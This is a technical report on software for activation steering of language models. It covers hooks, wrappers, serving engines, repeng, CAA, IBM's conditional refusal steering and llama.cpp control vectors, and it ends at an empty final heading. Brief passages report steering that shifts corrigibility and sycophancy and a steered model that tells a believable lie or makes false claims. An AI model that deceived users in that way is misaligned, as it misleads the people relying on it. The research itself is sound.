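# Software libraries and serving support for activation steering

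## What steering requires of software

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its weights or relying on the wording of the prompt. A program edits the numbers the model computes between input and output, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one or more points inside the network. A working vector for cheerfulness makes the replies more cheerful, and subtracting it makes them gloomier.

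Researchers wrote much of the early steering code in 2023 for individual papers. Packages for making and sharing vectors followed in 2024, alongside general libraries for editing a model's internals. In 2025 and 2026, developers began to add steering to the engines that serve models to many users at once. At its core, all of this software adds a vector to the model's activations, but two programs can get quite different behaviour from the same vector, for reasons that a paper can easily leave out.

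### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks; a model with 7 billion parameters often has 32. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes two corrections, one from its attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately, and it adds both to what came in. In the notation of *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), the state of a token after layer $l$ is

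$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Activations are the values in it, and in any other intermediate result of the computation.

The stream suits steering because every layer reads from the same sum and adds to it. Whatever a program adds after layer 15 is still in the sum when layers 16 and 25 read it. Researchers can also inspect the stream partway through with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step at earlier layers to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers this method.

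### Extraction and application

A steering tool has to find a vector and then use it. Finding it, or extraction, normally starts from contrast pairs: matched prompts that show and do not show the behaviour, such as the same question under an instruction to answer cheerfully and under an instruction to answer gloomily. The tool runs both prompts, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one from the other. Over $N$ pairs the simplest steering vector is the mean difference:

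$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(h_k^{+} - h_k^{-}\right)$$

Some tools use the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their mean. The length of the mean difference reflects how far apart the two sets of activations are, whereas a principal component conventionally has length 1. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so the tool must determine which of its two directions corresponds to "cheerful".

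Application happens during generation. At the chosen layer the tool replaces the activation $h$ by

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers away from the behaviour.

### The choices that fix a result

The formula leaves a good deal open. Anyone who wants to repeat a steering result needs to know at least the following:

1. The model revision, meaning the exact set of weights. A chat model and the base model beneath it have different activations, and a publisher can update weights without changing the name.
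2. The chat template, the markers that a chat model expects around each turn. Adding or dropping them changes the tokens, and so the activations.
3. The layer, and how the tool numbers layers.
4. The exact place in the layer: before it, between attention and MLP, after both, or on the output of one part before it joins the sum.
5. The token positions that extraction reads, for example the last token of the prompt or an average over a whole answer.
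6. Whether application covers the tokens of the prompt or only those that the model generates.
7. Whether the tool normalises $v$, that is, rescales it to a standard length.
8. The coefficient.

Steering tools can read the wrong token positions because programs run prompts in batches and pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If the padding is on the right, a tool that takes the last token of each sequence reads padding for the shorter prompts. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that two releases of Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard Python library for running open models, gave different outputs for GPT-2 at masked positions but the same outputs everywhere else. If this one user's report holds, upgrading the library would change the vector from a script that averages over padding by mistake, but not the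 vector from a correct script.

The effect of a steering coefficient depends on whether the software normalises the steering vector, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Take an activation $h = (30, 40)$, of length 50, and a steering vector $v = (0, 4)$, of length 4, with coefficient 8. A tool that uses $v$ raw adds $(0, 32)$ to give $(30, 72)$, which moves the activation by 32 and turns it by about 14 degrees. A tool that first scales $v$ to length 1 adds $(0, 8)$ to give $(30, 48)$, a move of 8 and a turn of about 5 degrees. The turn matters more than the added length because most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. The second tool needs a coefficient of 32 to match the first. If a paper reports "coefficient 8" without saying whether the vector was normalised, readers cannot tell how strong the steering was.

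Layer numbers can also cause off-by-one errors. The Transformers library can return the residual stream at every depth in a tuple called `hidden_states`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the tuple holds the output of the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) plus one entry per layer. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so its tuple has 13 entries, as a user observed in the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*. Programmers count blocks from zero, so `hidden_states[l+1]` is the output of block `l`. Someone who extracts a vector from `hidden_states[15]` and adds it to the output of `layers[15]` has taken it from block 14 and applied it one block late. The vectors at both places have the same width, so the program runs without an error.

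The last entry is an exception to this rule. The same user asked whether GPT-2's last hidden state comes before or after the model's final normalisation step. For Llama, Meta's family of open models, it comes after in the 4.x series of Hugging Face's Transformers, because the loop stores the stream before each block, applies the final normalisation after the last block, and only then stores the last entry. In a 32-block Llama, `hidden_states[31]` is the raw output of block 30 and `hidden_states[32]` is the normalised output of block 31. The tuple does not contain the raw output of block 31, so a tool that needs it must fetch it from the block itself.

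Other models and tools follow different conventions. Most vision models in Transformers return the last entry without the final normalisation, as the developer zucchini-nlp (2025) explained in a fix of October 2025. Until then, a shared helper function had applied the language-model convention to them and returned the wrong states. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, can also save activations, and its *Hidden State Extraction* warns that the last layer's output comes without the final normalisation. To request that output, the user passes the number of layers as the layer id, which is one more than the last block's index. So for the same Llama model, what are called the last layer's hidden states include the final normalisation in Transformers but not in vLLM.

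### Hooks and wrappers

Most open models run in PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network out of nested modules. PyTorch lets a user attach a function to any module, and it calls that function each time the module has produced its output. Such a function is a hook. If it returns a value, PyTorch uses the value in place of the original output:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
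        return (output[0] + alpha * v,) + output[1:]
    return output + alpha * v

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(steer)
model.generate(**inputs)
handle.remove()
```

The code tests for a tuple because a layer returns a tensor (an array of numbers) in some architectures and a tuple containing one in others. *nnterp* (2025), which presents a library that puts one naming scheme over many architectures, gives this difference as a reason for the library's own accessors. A user who forgets the last line steers every later run in the same session, including the baseline that is meant to be unsteered.

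A wrapper reaches the same end by replacing the layer with a new module that encloses it:

```python
class Steered(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, layer):
        super().__init__()
        self.layer = layer
    def forward(self, *args, **kwargs):
        return steer(self.layer, args, self.layer(*args, **kwargs))

model.model.layers[15] = Steered(model.model.layers[15])
```

Wrappers are easy to read and change, but they hide the layer's own attributes, so code elsewhere that needs one of them can fail. A user can also steer with no extra code at run time by adding $\alpha v$ to the bias (the constant term) of the last linear step in a layer's MLP, which shifts the residual stream by the same amount at every position. Llama models normally have no bias there, so the user must create one, and every change of vector or strength means editing the model.

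Both code samples steer the prompt as well as the generated tokens. The first forward pass (one run through all the layers) processes the whole prompt, and each later pass processes one new token. Steering only on single-token passes leaves the prompt unsteered, but it also leaves the first generated token unsteered, because the model predicts that token at the end of the pass over the prompt.

### What a serving engine does differently

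Adding the vector itself takes almost no computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of context, Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that one vector adds about 0.00019% to the computation for each new token. Wu also lists "extra checkpoints and integration effort" as a drawback of steering vectors, and integration is the difficult part in a serving engine. Such an engine runs its own model code instead of the Transformers code. vLLM's developers, for example, describe their Llama as an "inference-only" model compatible with Hugging Face's weights, which means that it loads the same weights into different modules. Serving engines also get their speed from several techniques that simple hooks are not designed to handle.

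Continuous batching merges tokens from many requests, at different stages, into one forward pass. New requests join as others finish, which keeps the GPU busy. The hook shown above would add its vector to every token in the pass, so it would steer other users' requests as well as the intended one. vLLM plug-ins therefore have to track which rows of the batch belong to which request.

The KV cache stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, vectors that later tokens use to attend to them, so the model need not recompute them at every step. In Hugging Face Transformers, this cache is called `past_key_values`. Steering a token at layer 15 alters its keys and values in all later layers, and these continue to influence the text after steering stops. Prefix caching can carry the effects of steering into other requests. When two requests begin with the same tokens, such as a long system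 prompt, the engine computes the cache for those tokens once and uses it for both. This is an error if only one request steers its prompt, because the activations differ even though the tokens match. An engine can safely share the prompt's cache if steering applies only to generated tokens, at least until the next turn of the conversation, when the steered reply becomes part of the prompt.

Launching thousands of small GPU operations from Python takes time, so engines record the sequence once as a CUDA graph and replay it without running the Python code. A hook attached after the recording never runs. If a hook is attached earlier, the graph keeps only the GPU operations it issued during the recording, so every replay follows the same branch of any `if` in the hook's Python code. AWS's *Tensor Capture Design* describes a related arrangement for Amazon's own chips, in which the compiler builds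 hooks that the user registered before the warm-up run into the model. Ordinary hooks work in eager mode, where the engine runs each operation from Python, but this loses the speed of the recorded graph.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. Usually, each GPU computes a partial result and the engine sums them, leaving every GPU with a full copy of the residual stream. A steering tool must add its vector to each of those copies. If it adds the vector to each partial result instead, the sum includes the vector once per GPU, so with four GPUs the effective coefficient is four times what the user set.

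### Rerunning, matching and reusing

People call a steering result reproducible in more than one sense, and shared software could help with each to a different degree.

The least demanding kind of reproduction is to rerun the original code with the same data, weights and library versions and get the same numbers. If the script samples text at random, the seed has to match as well. A successful rerun shows that the code is complete and produced the published figures, but not that the method does what the paper describes, because a script that applies its vector one block late will repeat the error on every run.

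Matching a result in another tool is harder. A researcher who used hooks in Transformers and a colleague who uses vLLM need all eight choices stated in terms that do not depend on either program, which rules out "layer 15". They also cannot expect identical text, because different GPU code rounds differently and a small difference early in a reply can change everything after it. A fair comparison uses scores for the behaviour over many prompts, and both researchers must score in the same way.

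Someone who downloads a published vector needs neither the contrast pairs nor the extraction code. However, the vector is specific to one model. It can't be added in a model of a different width, and in an unrelated model of the same width it points in an arbitrary direction. The user must also know where in the network to add the vector, which tokens to apply it to, and at what strength. File formats differ in how much of this they record. For example, if a file contains the invented vector of length 4 and the note "use 8", the user can't tell whether to multiply the vector by 8, which gives a push of 32, or rescale it to give a push of 8.

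## Code written for single papers, 2023 to early 2024

Four research groups published steering methods in 2023. The methods differ in where they add the vector, which tokens they steer and how they set its strength.

### Where each paper added its vector

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) steered GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Its method, ActAdd, runs on TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models. The code pads the shorter prompt to match the longer one, records the residual stream at the input of a chosen layer for both, and subtracts one from the other at every token position. The paper's "steering vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors. The code adds this sequence to the first tokens of the user's prompt and leaves the rest unchanged.

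Both prompts begin with the same start-of-text marker. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the difference at the marker is zero. A pair of one-token prompts therefore directly changes the activations at only one position in the user's prompt. That change affects all later tokens, including the reply, through attention.

Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient by grid search. Typical coefficients had an absolute value between 3 and 15. The anger vector used 10 before layer 20, and a vector for praise used 15 before layer 6. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 before layer 20 produced broken sentences. The same coefficient can steer by different amounts even within this paper, because it multiplies the raw difference, whose length depends on the prompts and the layer, and because the residual stream of GPT-2-XL is much shorter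 in the earliest layers than at layer 20.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered the attention part of the layer to try to get more truthful answers from LLaMA and two models fine-tuned from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own output. They trained simple classifiers on these outputs, using questions with answers labelled true or false, and picked the heads that best separated the two kinds of answer. For every new token, they shifted only those heads' outputs, in the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true ones.

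The layer combines its heads linearly, so a constant shift to some heads adds a constant vector to the attention output. A tool can therefore reproduce the method by editing the attention output, but not by editing only the output of whole layers, because by then the layer's MLP has already processed the unshifted residual stream.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied its methods to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, and its released code uses wrappers to steer models. Floyed adapted that code for PandaGuard, a project on defending language models (*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec*, 2024). A companion file, *rep_control_pipeline* (Floyed, 2024), connects the adapted code to the text-generation pipeline in Hugging Face's Transformers.

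In Floyed's copy, the user can wrap a whole layer or just its attention, its MLP or either of its two normalisation steps. Each wrapped layer holds its own vector, so the user can steer many layers at once. By default the wrapper steers every token except padding, including prompt tokens, but the user can specify positions instead. The wrapper has no coefficient setting, so the user has to multiply the vector by the coefficient beforehand. One mode adds the vector if the activation already points in its general direction and subtracts it otherwise, which strengthens the existing tendency.

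Another option rescales each steered activation to its length before steering. This differs from normalising the steering vector. In the invented example from the previous section, adding $(0, 32)$ to $(30, 40)$ gives $(30, 72)$, and rescaling that to length 50 gives about $(19, 46)$. The steered activation keeps its direction but is shorter here, so the corrections that later layers add are larger relative to it.

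Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered Llama 2 Chat at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They loaded the models with Transformers and modified them in PyTorch. Their method, CAA, uses contrast pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the answer letter at the end. The steering vector is the mean difference in activations at that letter. They add it to the residual stream at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt.

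They chose the layer by steering at each one in turn with coefficients of 1 and −1 and measuring the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. Larger coefficients made open-ended answers worse, so they used only a limited range.

The results for combining CAA with system prompts come from the 13-billion-parameter model steered at layer 13, so repeating the test at the best layer would give different numbers. With no system prompt, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts being changed, from 0.57 to 0.83. The same coefficient lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, the one that tells users what they want to hear, from 0.63 to 0.60.

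For a 20-token prompt and a 100-token reply, ActAdd with one-token steering prompts edits 1 token position, CAA edits about 100, and the Representation Engineering wrapper at its default setting edits about 120.

### Why wrappers tie code to one architecture

The wrapper in Floyed's copy is quite general. It passes on any arguments the layer receives and accepts either a tensor or a tuple as output. The code that finds the layer is less flexible. It looks in `model.model.layers`, where Transformers stores Llama's layers, but GPT-2's layers are in `transformer.h`. It also expects parts named `self_attn`, `input_layernorm` and `post_attention_layernorm`, which are named `attn`, `ln_1` and `ln_2` in GPT-2. Mistral's models use the same names as Llama, so the code has a fair chance of running on them unchanged.

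Wrapping a layer also prevents other code from reaching its parts by their original paths, because `layers[5].mlp` becomes `layers[5].block.mlp`. The copy handles this by checking for a wrapper each time it needs a part and choosing the path accordingly.

The developers of Steering Vectors, a later library that uses hooks, criticise the official Representation Engineering and CAA code for needing a new wrapper for every model and every type of layer. They also argue that replacing layers changes the model's architecture, which can surprise users who don't know about it. They are right about the architecture but overstate the need for new wrappers, at least for the Representation Engineering code, where only the names need changing. Hooks depend on those names too. For example, the hook in the previous section starts from `model.model.layers[15]`. Any library that supports many models must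 specify where the layers are in each architecture, whether it uses hooks or wrappers.

The wrapper code spread anyway, mostly by copying. Vogel (2024) acknowledges that some of the code in *repeng*, a package for making control vectors, derives from the Representation Engineering repository.

### TransformerLens and baukit

TransformerLens gets round the naming problem by loading a model's weights into its own implementation. Every architecture it supports then has the same names, so `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering block 6 in GPT-2 and in Llama alike. According to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens*, an introduction to the library, a user can cache any internal activation and add functions that edit, remove or replace it as the model runs. That covers both extraction and application:

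```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-xl")
name = "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"
_, love = model.run_with_cache(" Love")
_, hate = model.run_with_cache(" Hate")
v = love[name] - hate[name]   # needs equal token counts

def steer(resid, hook):
    if resid.shape[1] > 1:    # only the pass over the prompt
        resid[:, :v.shape[1]] += 5 * v
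    return resid

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, steer)]):
    model.generate("I hate you because")
```

This outlines ActAdd, using the coefficient and layer from its best-known example. The prompt must be at least as long as the steering prompts.

Someone has to write and test a TransformerLens conversion for each architecture, so a new model may be missing. The library was once called EasyTransformer, and its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* warns of breaking changes since the rename and directs users with legacy code to an older version. The ActAdd team considered moving away from TransformerLens to save memory. A later section covers TransformerLens' speed.

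TransformerLens also changes the activations by design. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 1,600 values in the residual stream before each part of a layer reads them, so that mean has no effect on the predictions. By default, TransformerLens therefore adjusts the weights so that everything written to the stream has a mean of zero. Where the Transformers implementation holds $h$, TransformerLens holds

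$$\tilde{h} = h - \bar{h}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the values in $h$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The two implementations predict the same tokens up to rounding, but anyone who compares their hidden states will find that they disagree. A steering vector still works after a move from one to the other, since the model discards the part that differs. A user who normalises the vector first will get a slightly different strength, because the two versions have different lengths. Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract a mean, so this adjustment doesn't apply to it.

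Even people who knew TransformerLens well could be unsure whether it affected a result. Turner and colleagues list adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate", at coefficient 3 before layer 10, among their failures. One reader used TransformerLens to compare both versions blind at coefficient 5, and found the outputs about equally loving and coherent. The reader first suspected that the library's centring explained why subtracting "Hate" made no difference, but dropped the idea after learning that centring doesn't change the model's predictions. The test was small and informal, and it used a different coefficient from the paper, so it doesn't settle whether subtracting "Hate" is necessary.

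TransformerLens later changed its approach in version 3, which introduced TransformerBridge. This class wraps the Transformers model, gives its parts TransformerLens names and leaves the weights unprocessed by default. The older class remains available for existing code.

Baukit, a small library by the researcher David Bau, leaves the model in Transformers and only manages the hooks. Its `Trace` object records a module's output, and can edit it if the user supplies a function:

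```python
from baukit import Trace

def steer(output):
    return (output[0] + alpha * v,) + output[1:]

with Trace(model.model.layers[15], edit_output=steer):
    model.generate(**inputs)
```

This version assumes a layer that returns a tuple. Baukit removes the hook when the `with` block ends, so steering can't affect a later baseline run. It works on any PyTorch model, including newly released ones, but the user must find the path to the layer and know what the layer returns. The same research group later released nnsight, a larger intervention framework.

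In early 2024, people new to steering had no obvious default among these options. *Implementing activation steering* (annahdo, 2024), a repository with an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, implements steering on GPT-2-XL in five ways: with a custom wrapper, TransformerLens, baukit, plain PyTorch hooks and an edited bias. The author liked baukit best. They had started with wrappers after seeing them in code by Nina Panickssery, and found them easy to modify but likely to become a large project for anyone who wanted to support many models. Other researchers would recognise code written with TransformerLens, but the author found it hard to reproduce the original model's hidden states exactly, and attributed this to the library's many tricky parameters. The centring described above would be enough to cause such a mismatch on GPT-2-XL.

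These are one person's impressions, with no measurements of speed or accuracy. The comparison is still useful because the model and basic method stay the same and only the software changes.

### Rerunning the code and changing the model

Readers in early 2024 could rerun much of this work because the code for ActAdd, Representation Engineering and CAA was public. Turner and colleagues also provided notebooks that reproduced their example completions. Computing a CAA vector took less than five minutes on a single GPU, according to Panickssery and colleagues. Their scores for open-ended answers were harder to reproduce because GPT-4 assigned them, and readers could use GPT-4 only through OpenAI, which could change or retire it.

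In a later revision of their paper, Turner's team made ActAdd easier to check by listing the version of TransformerLens they used (1.4.0), linking each experiment to its code, and archiving the code on Zenodo, a repository for research data. They mainly steer Llama-3.1-8B in this version, and they report that ActAdd is not state of the art, though it had first seemed to be. On a dataset of posts from the forum board /pol/, it reduced toxicity by 6%, compared with 37% for the best alternative.

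Trying another model took more work. The user always had to extract new vectors, and the other changes depended on the codebase. With ActAdd, the user could change the model's name in one line if TransformerLens supported the model, but then had to search again for a layer and coefficient. One user got the ActAdd code running on the open model GPT-J-6B, but struggled to find a coefficient and position that reproduced the love-hate result. With the Representation Engineering wrappers, the user had to change paths and names unless the model was laid out like Llama, in which case few changes were needed. With CAA, the user also had to replace Llama 2's instruction tags with the new model's chat template and make sure that steering still began where the prompt ended.

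Whoever did this work on CAA did it in a private copy. ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a page of repository statistics from June 2026, counts 278 commits to the CAA repository, all by one person. It also lists 64 forks, or copies under other accounts. The repository last changed in May 2024.

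## Control-vector packages and llama.cpp, from 2024

Starting in 2024, people could install steering code as a package instead of copying it from a paper's repository. Vogel published the first release of repeng on 21 January on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages. Six weeks later, repeng could export its vectors for llama.cpp, an engine written in C and C++ that runs models on ordinary computers. In both projects, a "control vector" is a set of steering vectors, usually one per layer.

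### Making a vector with repeng

The same developer, writing as vgel in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, demonstrated the package with an honesty vector for Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The contrast pairs come from a template in which one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "untruthful". Both prompts end with the same opening words of a simple factual sentence. The script takes about 300 such sentences from the Representation Engineering code. It makes many pairs from each sentence by cutting it off after the first token, then after the second, and so on, stopping a few tokens before the end.

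For every prompt, repeng records each layer's activations at the last token, where the model is about to continue the sentence in character. It subtracts the negative prompt's activations from the positive prompt's and computes the first principal component of the differences at each layer. If the negative prompts mostly score higher along this component than the positive ones, repeng flips its sign so that a positive coefficient pushes towards "honest". In vgel's example, the forward passes took 48 seconds and computing the principal components took another 20.

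The main calls are short:

```python
model = ControlModel(base_model, list(range(-5, -18, -1)))
vector = ControlVector.train(model, tokenizer, pairs)

model.set_control(vector, 2)
model.generate(**inputs)
model.reset()

vector.export_gguf("honest.gguf")
```

`ControlModel` replaces the listed layers with wrappers, a design repeng took from the Representation Engineering code. Negative layer numbers count from the end, so the list covers blocks 15 to 27. The simplified code in vgel's post adds the vector before a layer runs, whereas the package adds it to the layer's output, so code based on the post would steer one block early. Calling `reset` turns steering off. vgel warns users to do this before training another vector, because otherwise the old vector would affect the activations used to train the new one.

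A principal component has length 1, so a repeng coefficient of 2 moves the activation by 2 at each of the 13 wrapped layers. If all 13 directions pointed the same way, the moves would add up to 26. CAA multiplies a raw mean difference and adds it at a single layer, so CAA and repeng coefficients are not directly comparable.

The post also shows how narrow the useful range of coefficients can be. When asked what to tell a boss after a late party, the model steered with a coefficient of −2 claimed that the sky was green and that it had gone out on the moon. At −1.5, it gave a believable lie about a work event. With a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs, the model wrote a readable pitch for a television show at a coefficient of 1, but its output broke down into repeated characters at 2.2. These are single completions that vgel picked to show what steering can do, so they don't measure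 how often it works. All of them use a repetition penalty of 1.1, which vgel added to reduce glitches under steering by making the model less likely to reuse tokens. Anyone repeating the examples needs the same penalty.

### When the principal component misses the concept

Repeng's default method, `pca_diff`, has a weakness that follows from the definition of principal component analysis (PCA). Standard PCA subtracts the mean of the data before it looks for the direction of greatest variation. With $d_k$ for the difference between the two prompts of pair $k$, and $\bar d$ for the mean of these differences, it finds

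$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_k \left(u \cdot (d_k - \bar d)\right)^2$$

But $\bar d$ is the mean difference, the vector that CAA uses for steering. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 2), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −2). Their mean is (4, 0), so the concept points along the horizontal axis. Subtracting the mean leaves only vertical variation, and PCA returns (0, 1), at right angles to the concept. If the differences were (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), PCA would return the right direction, because the pairs would vary in how strongly they show the concept. Repeng's default depends on this variation. Its templates probably supply some, since a persona may show more clearly after some sentence openings than after others.

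In *Two bugs in repeng*, the user bamdad describes a case in which the method fails completely. bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and changed only the word in the negative prompt. Every difference then contained the same positive activation, so subtracting the mean removed it. The resulting vector matched the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer. Vectors from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4, while mean differences from the same halves agreed at about 0.98. bamdad limits the claim to datasets with a fixed positive prompt and does not say that repeng's usual templates fail.

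Repeng has an alternative, `pca_center`, which subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. Each pair then contributes $d_k/2$ and $-d_k/2$, so the dataset's mean is zero and PCA has nothing to subtract. On the four invented differences above, this method returns (1, 0), the right direction. According to the change log collected by Safety CLI, a company that tracks software packages, `pca_center` is more accurate, but `pca_diff` remains the default.

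bamdad's other complaint concerns reruns. For activations as wide as a language model's, the PCA routine that repeng calls switches to a randomised algorithm, and repeng doesn't set the seed. The same prompts can then give a different vector each time. Strong concepts hardly changed between runs, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity fell to between 0.52 and 0.90, which means that the vectors differed by roughly 26 to 59 degrees. bamdad submitted a one-line fix. This is one user's report, though the cause is easy to check in the code. Until a fix reaches users, a paper that steers with repeng should publish the vector itself, because the script and data may not be enough to recreate it.

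### Repeng's limits and releases

Vogel states that training control vectors does not work on mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral. In these models, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Vogel thinks the problem could be fixed with some work, but the warning was still there in August 2026. The limitation affects more models than it did in early 2024, because many large open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, now use a mixture-of-experts design.

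Most of repeng's development took place in its first year. Version 0.2.0, released on 4 March 2024, added GGUF export and let users add and subtract control vectors. GPT-2 support came the next day. Vogel withdrew version 0.3.0 and replaced it on the same day, 2 July, with 0.3.1, which added `pca_center` and an import function for GGUF files. According to Safety CLI, 0.3.1 also fixed training on models that pad prompts on the right, such as Llama 3, so Llama 3 vectors trained with older versions may come partly from padding. Version 0.4.0, released on 14 December 2024, is still the latest on PyPI, so anyone who installs repeng from there gets the unseeded PCA.

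### Steering Vectors and IBM's conditional steering

The Steering Vectors library, which avoids wrappers, does the same job with PyTorch hooks:

```python
from steering_vectors import train_steering_vector

vector = train_steering_vector(model, tokenizer, pairs)
with vector.apply(model, multiplier=2):
    model.generate(**inputs)
```

As in baukit, the hooks last only as long as the `with` block. By default, Steering Vectors uses the mean difference, which avoids the centring problem, and doesn't rescale the result. Switching from repeng to Steering Vectors therefore changes both the direction and the strength, even with the same pairs and multiplier. The library supports models including GPT, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Pythia, and draws on CAA and Representation Engineering.

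With either package, steering affects every request while it is on. That is a problem for behaviours such as refusal, which the user wants in answer to some requests and not others. IBM released its activation-steering library in 2024 alongside *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a paper by Lee, Padhi and colleagues that tackles this problem. The library uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ is an ordinary steering vector, for example one that makes the model refuse. The condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt, such as requests for hate speech. During the pass over the prompt, the library measures how similar the activations are to $c$, and it steers only if the similarity passes a threshold $\theta$:

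$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{prompt}}, c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user can also reverse the test and steer when the similarity is below the threshold $\theta$. The library can search for the $\theta$ and test layer that best separate labelled examples.

The condition acts as a small classifier. If it misses a harmful request, the model answers as if unsteered, and if it fires on a harmless one, the model refuses unnecessarily. Someone repeating a result needs the condition vector, its layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison, in addition to the eight choices that ordinary steering requires. The GGUF files that repeng writes for llama.cpp have no standard place for any of these four.

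### What a GGUF control vector records

People often run llama.cpp with quantised models, which typically store each weight in around four bits instead of sixteen. The engine builds the computation from its own code for each model architecture, so Python hooks and wrappers can't reach its layers. Pull request 5970, *llama : add support for control vectors*, therefore built the feature into the engine itself. In this implementation, the engine adds the vector to each layer's output, after the MLP, at every token in both the prompt and the reply.

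The vectors come in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp also uses for models. A GGUF file contains named fields and named arrays of numbers. llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp*, the source of the engine's own tool for making vectors, writes three fields:

- `general.architecture`, which is always "controlvector" and identifies the type of file;
- `controlvector.model_hint`, the architecture of the model that the vectors came from;
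- `controlvector.layer_count`, the number of vectors in the file.

The vectors come next, named `direction.1`, `direction.2` and so on. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, there are 31 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about half a megabyte in all.

The hint gives only the model's architecture. llama.cpp classifies Mistral-7B as "llama", so vectors that the generator makes for Mistral-7B and for Llama 2 7B carry the same hint. The loader in the original change ignores this field. It checks that the vectors have the right width, which is 4,096 for both models, so it would load a Mistral-7B vector into Llama 2 7B without a warning.

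The table below takes the eight choices that fix a steering result and shows how the file and the engine handle each one.

| Choice | In the GGUF file | What llama.cpp does |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | Architecture name only | Checks the width |
| Chat template | No | Runs the prompt that the user supplies |
| Layer | A number for each vector | Steers at every layer in the file unless the user gives a range |
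| Place in the layer | No | Adds the vector to the layer's output |
| Token positions for extraction | No | Does not need them |
| Prompt or generated tokens | No | Steers both |
| Normalisation | No label | Uses the vector at its stored length |
| Coefficient | No | Uses 1 unless the user sets a strength |

The file also leaves out the contrast pairs, the extraction method and the software version. A GGUF file could hold all of this in extra fields, which the loader would skip. Some publishers put the information elsewhere. Vivy1, for example, shares a control vector for a Gemma 4 model as a GGUF file and identifies the exact model in a separate manifest.

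The missing layer range matters even for the route that Vogel recommends, from repeng to llama.cpp. In the honesty example, repeng computed vectors for 31 layers but steered at only 13 of them. `ControlModel` holds the list of those 13 layers, not the vector, so the export writes all 31. If the user loads the file into llama.cpp at the same strength without setting a range, llama.cpp steers at more than twice as many layers as repeng did. To match the original, the user has to know the first and last layers of the range, 15 and 27, and enter them on the command line.

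### Generating vectors inside llama.cpp

At first, llama.cpp could apply control vectors but not make them. The file history of llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* shows that developers added a generator on 15 June 2024 (pull request 7514). The generator runs on GGUF models, so a user can extract a vector from the same quantised weights that it will steer. According to llama.cpp's *Add cvector-generator example*, a prototype wrote a file that the engine accepted as a control vector, but the steered model produced gibberish. The loader checks the file's structure, not whether the direction steers the model as intended.

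The generator's method differs from repeng's. It pads the shorter prompt of each pair with spaces and takes the difference at every token position, whereas repeng uses only the last token. It then discards the positions where the difference is zero, which are mostly in the shared opening of the two prompts. It runs one PCA per layer on the remaining positions from all pairs, so a long pair counts for more than a short one. Ten days after the first version, change 8069 improved prompt handling and added a mean option, which averages the differences instead of running PCA. The file format doesn't record which method produced the vector.

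The generator and the loader also number layers differently. The generator starts with the output of block 0 and leaves out the last block. The loader rejects any file that contains `direction.0`, so the vector from block 0 has to be stored as `direction.1`, which the engine adds to the output of block 1. Each vector is therefore added one block after the block it came from. This is the off-by-one error described at the start of the report, here within a single project. It probably does little harm, because the residual stream changes only gradually from one block to the next, but anyone comparing llama.cpp with a careful Python script can expect a small difference for this reason alone.

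llama.cpp's instructions for the generator advise users to steer at layers above 10, and their example applies a vector at layers 10 to 31 with a strength of 0.8. They give no measurements to support either recommendation.

### Models that ignored the vector

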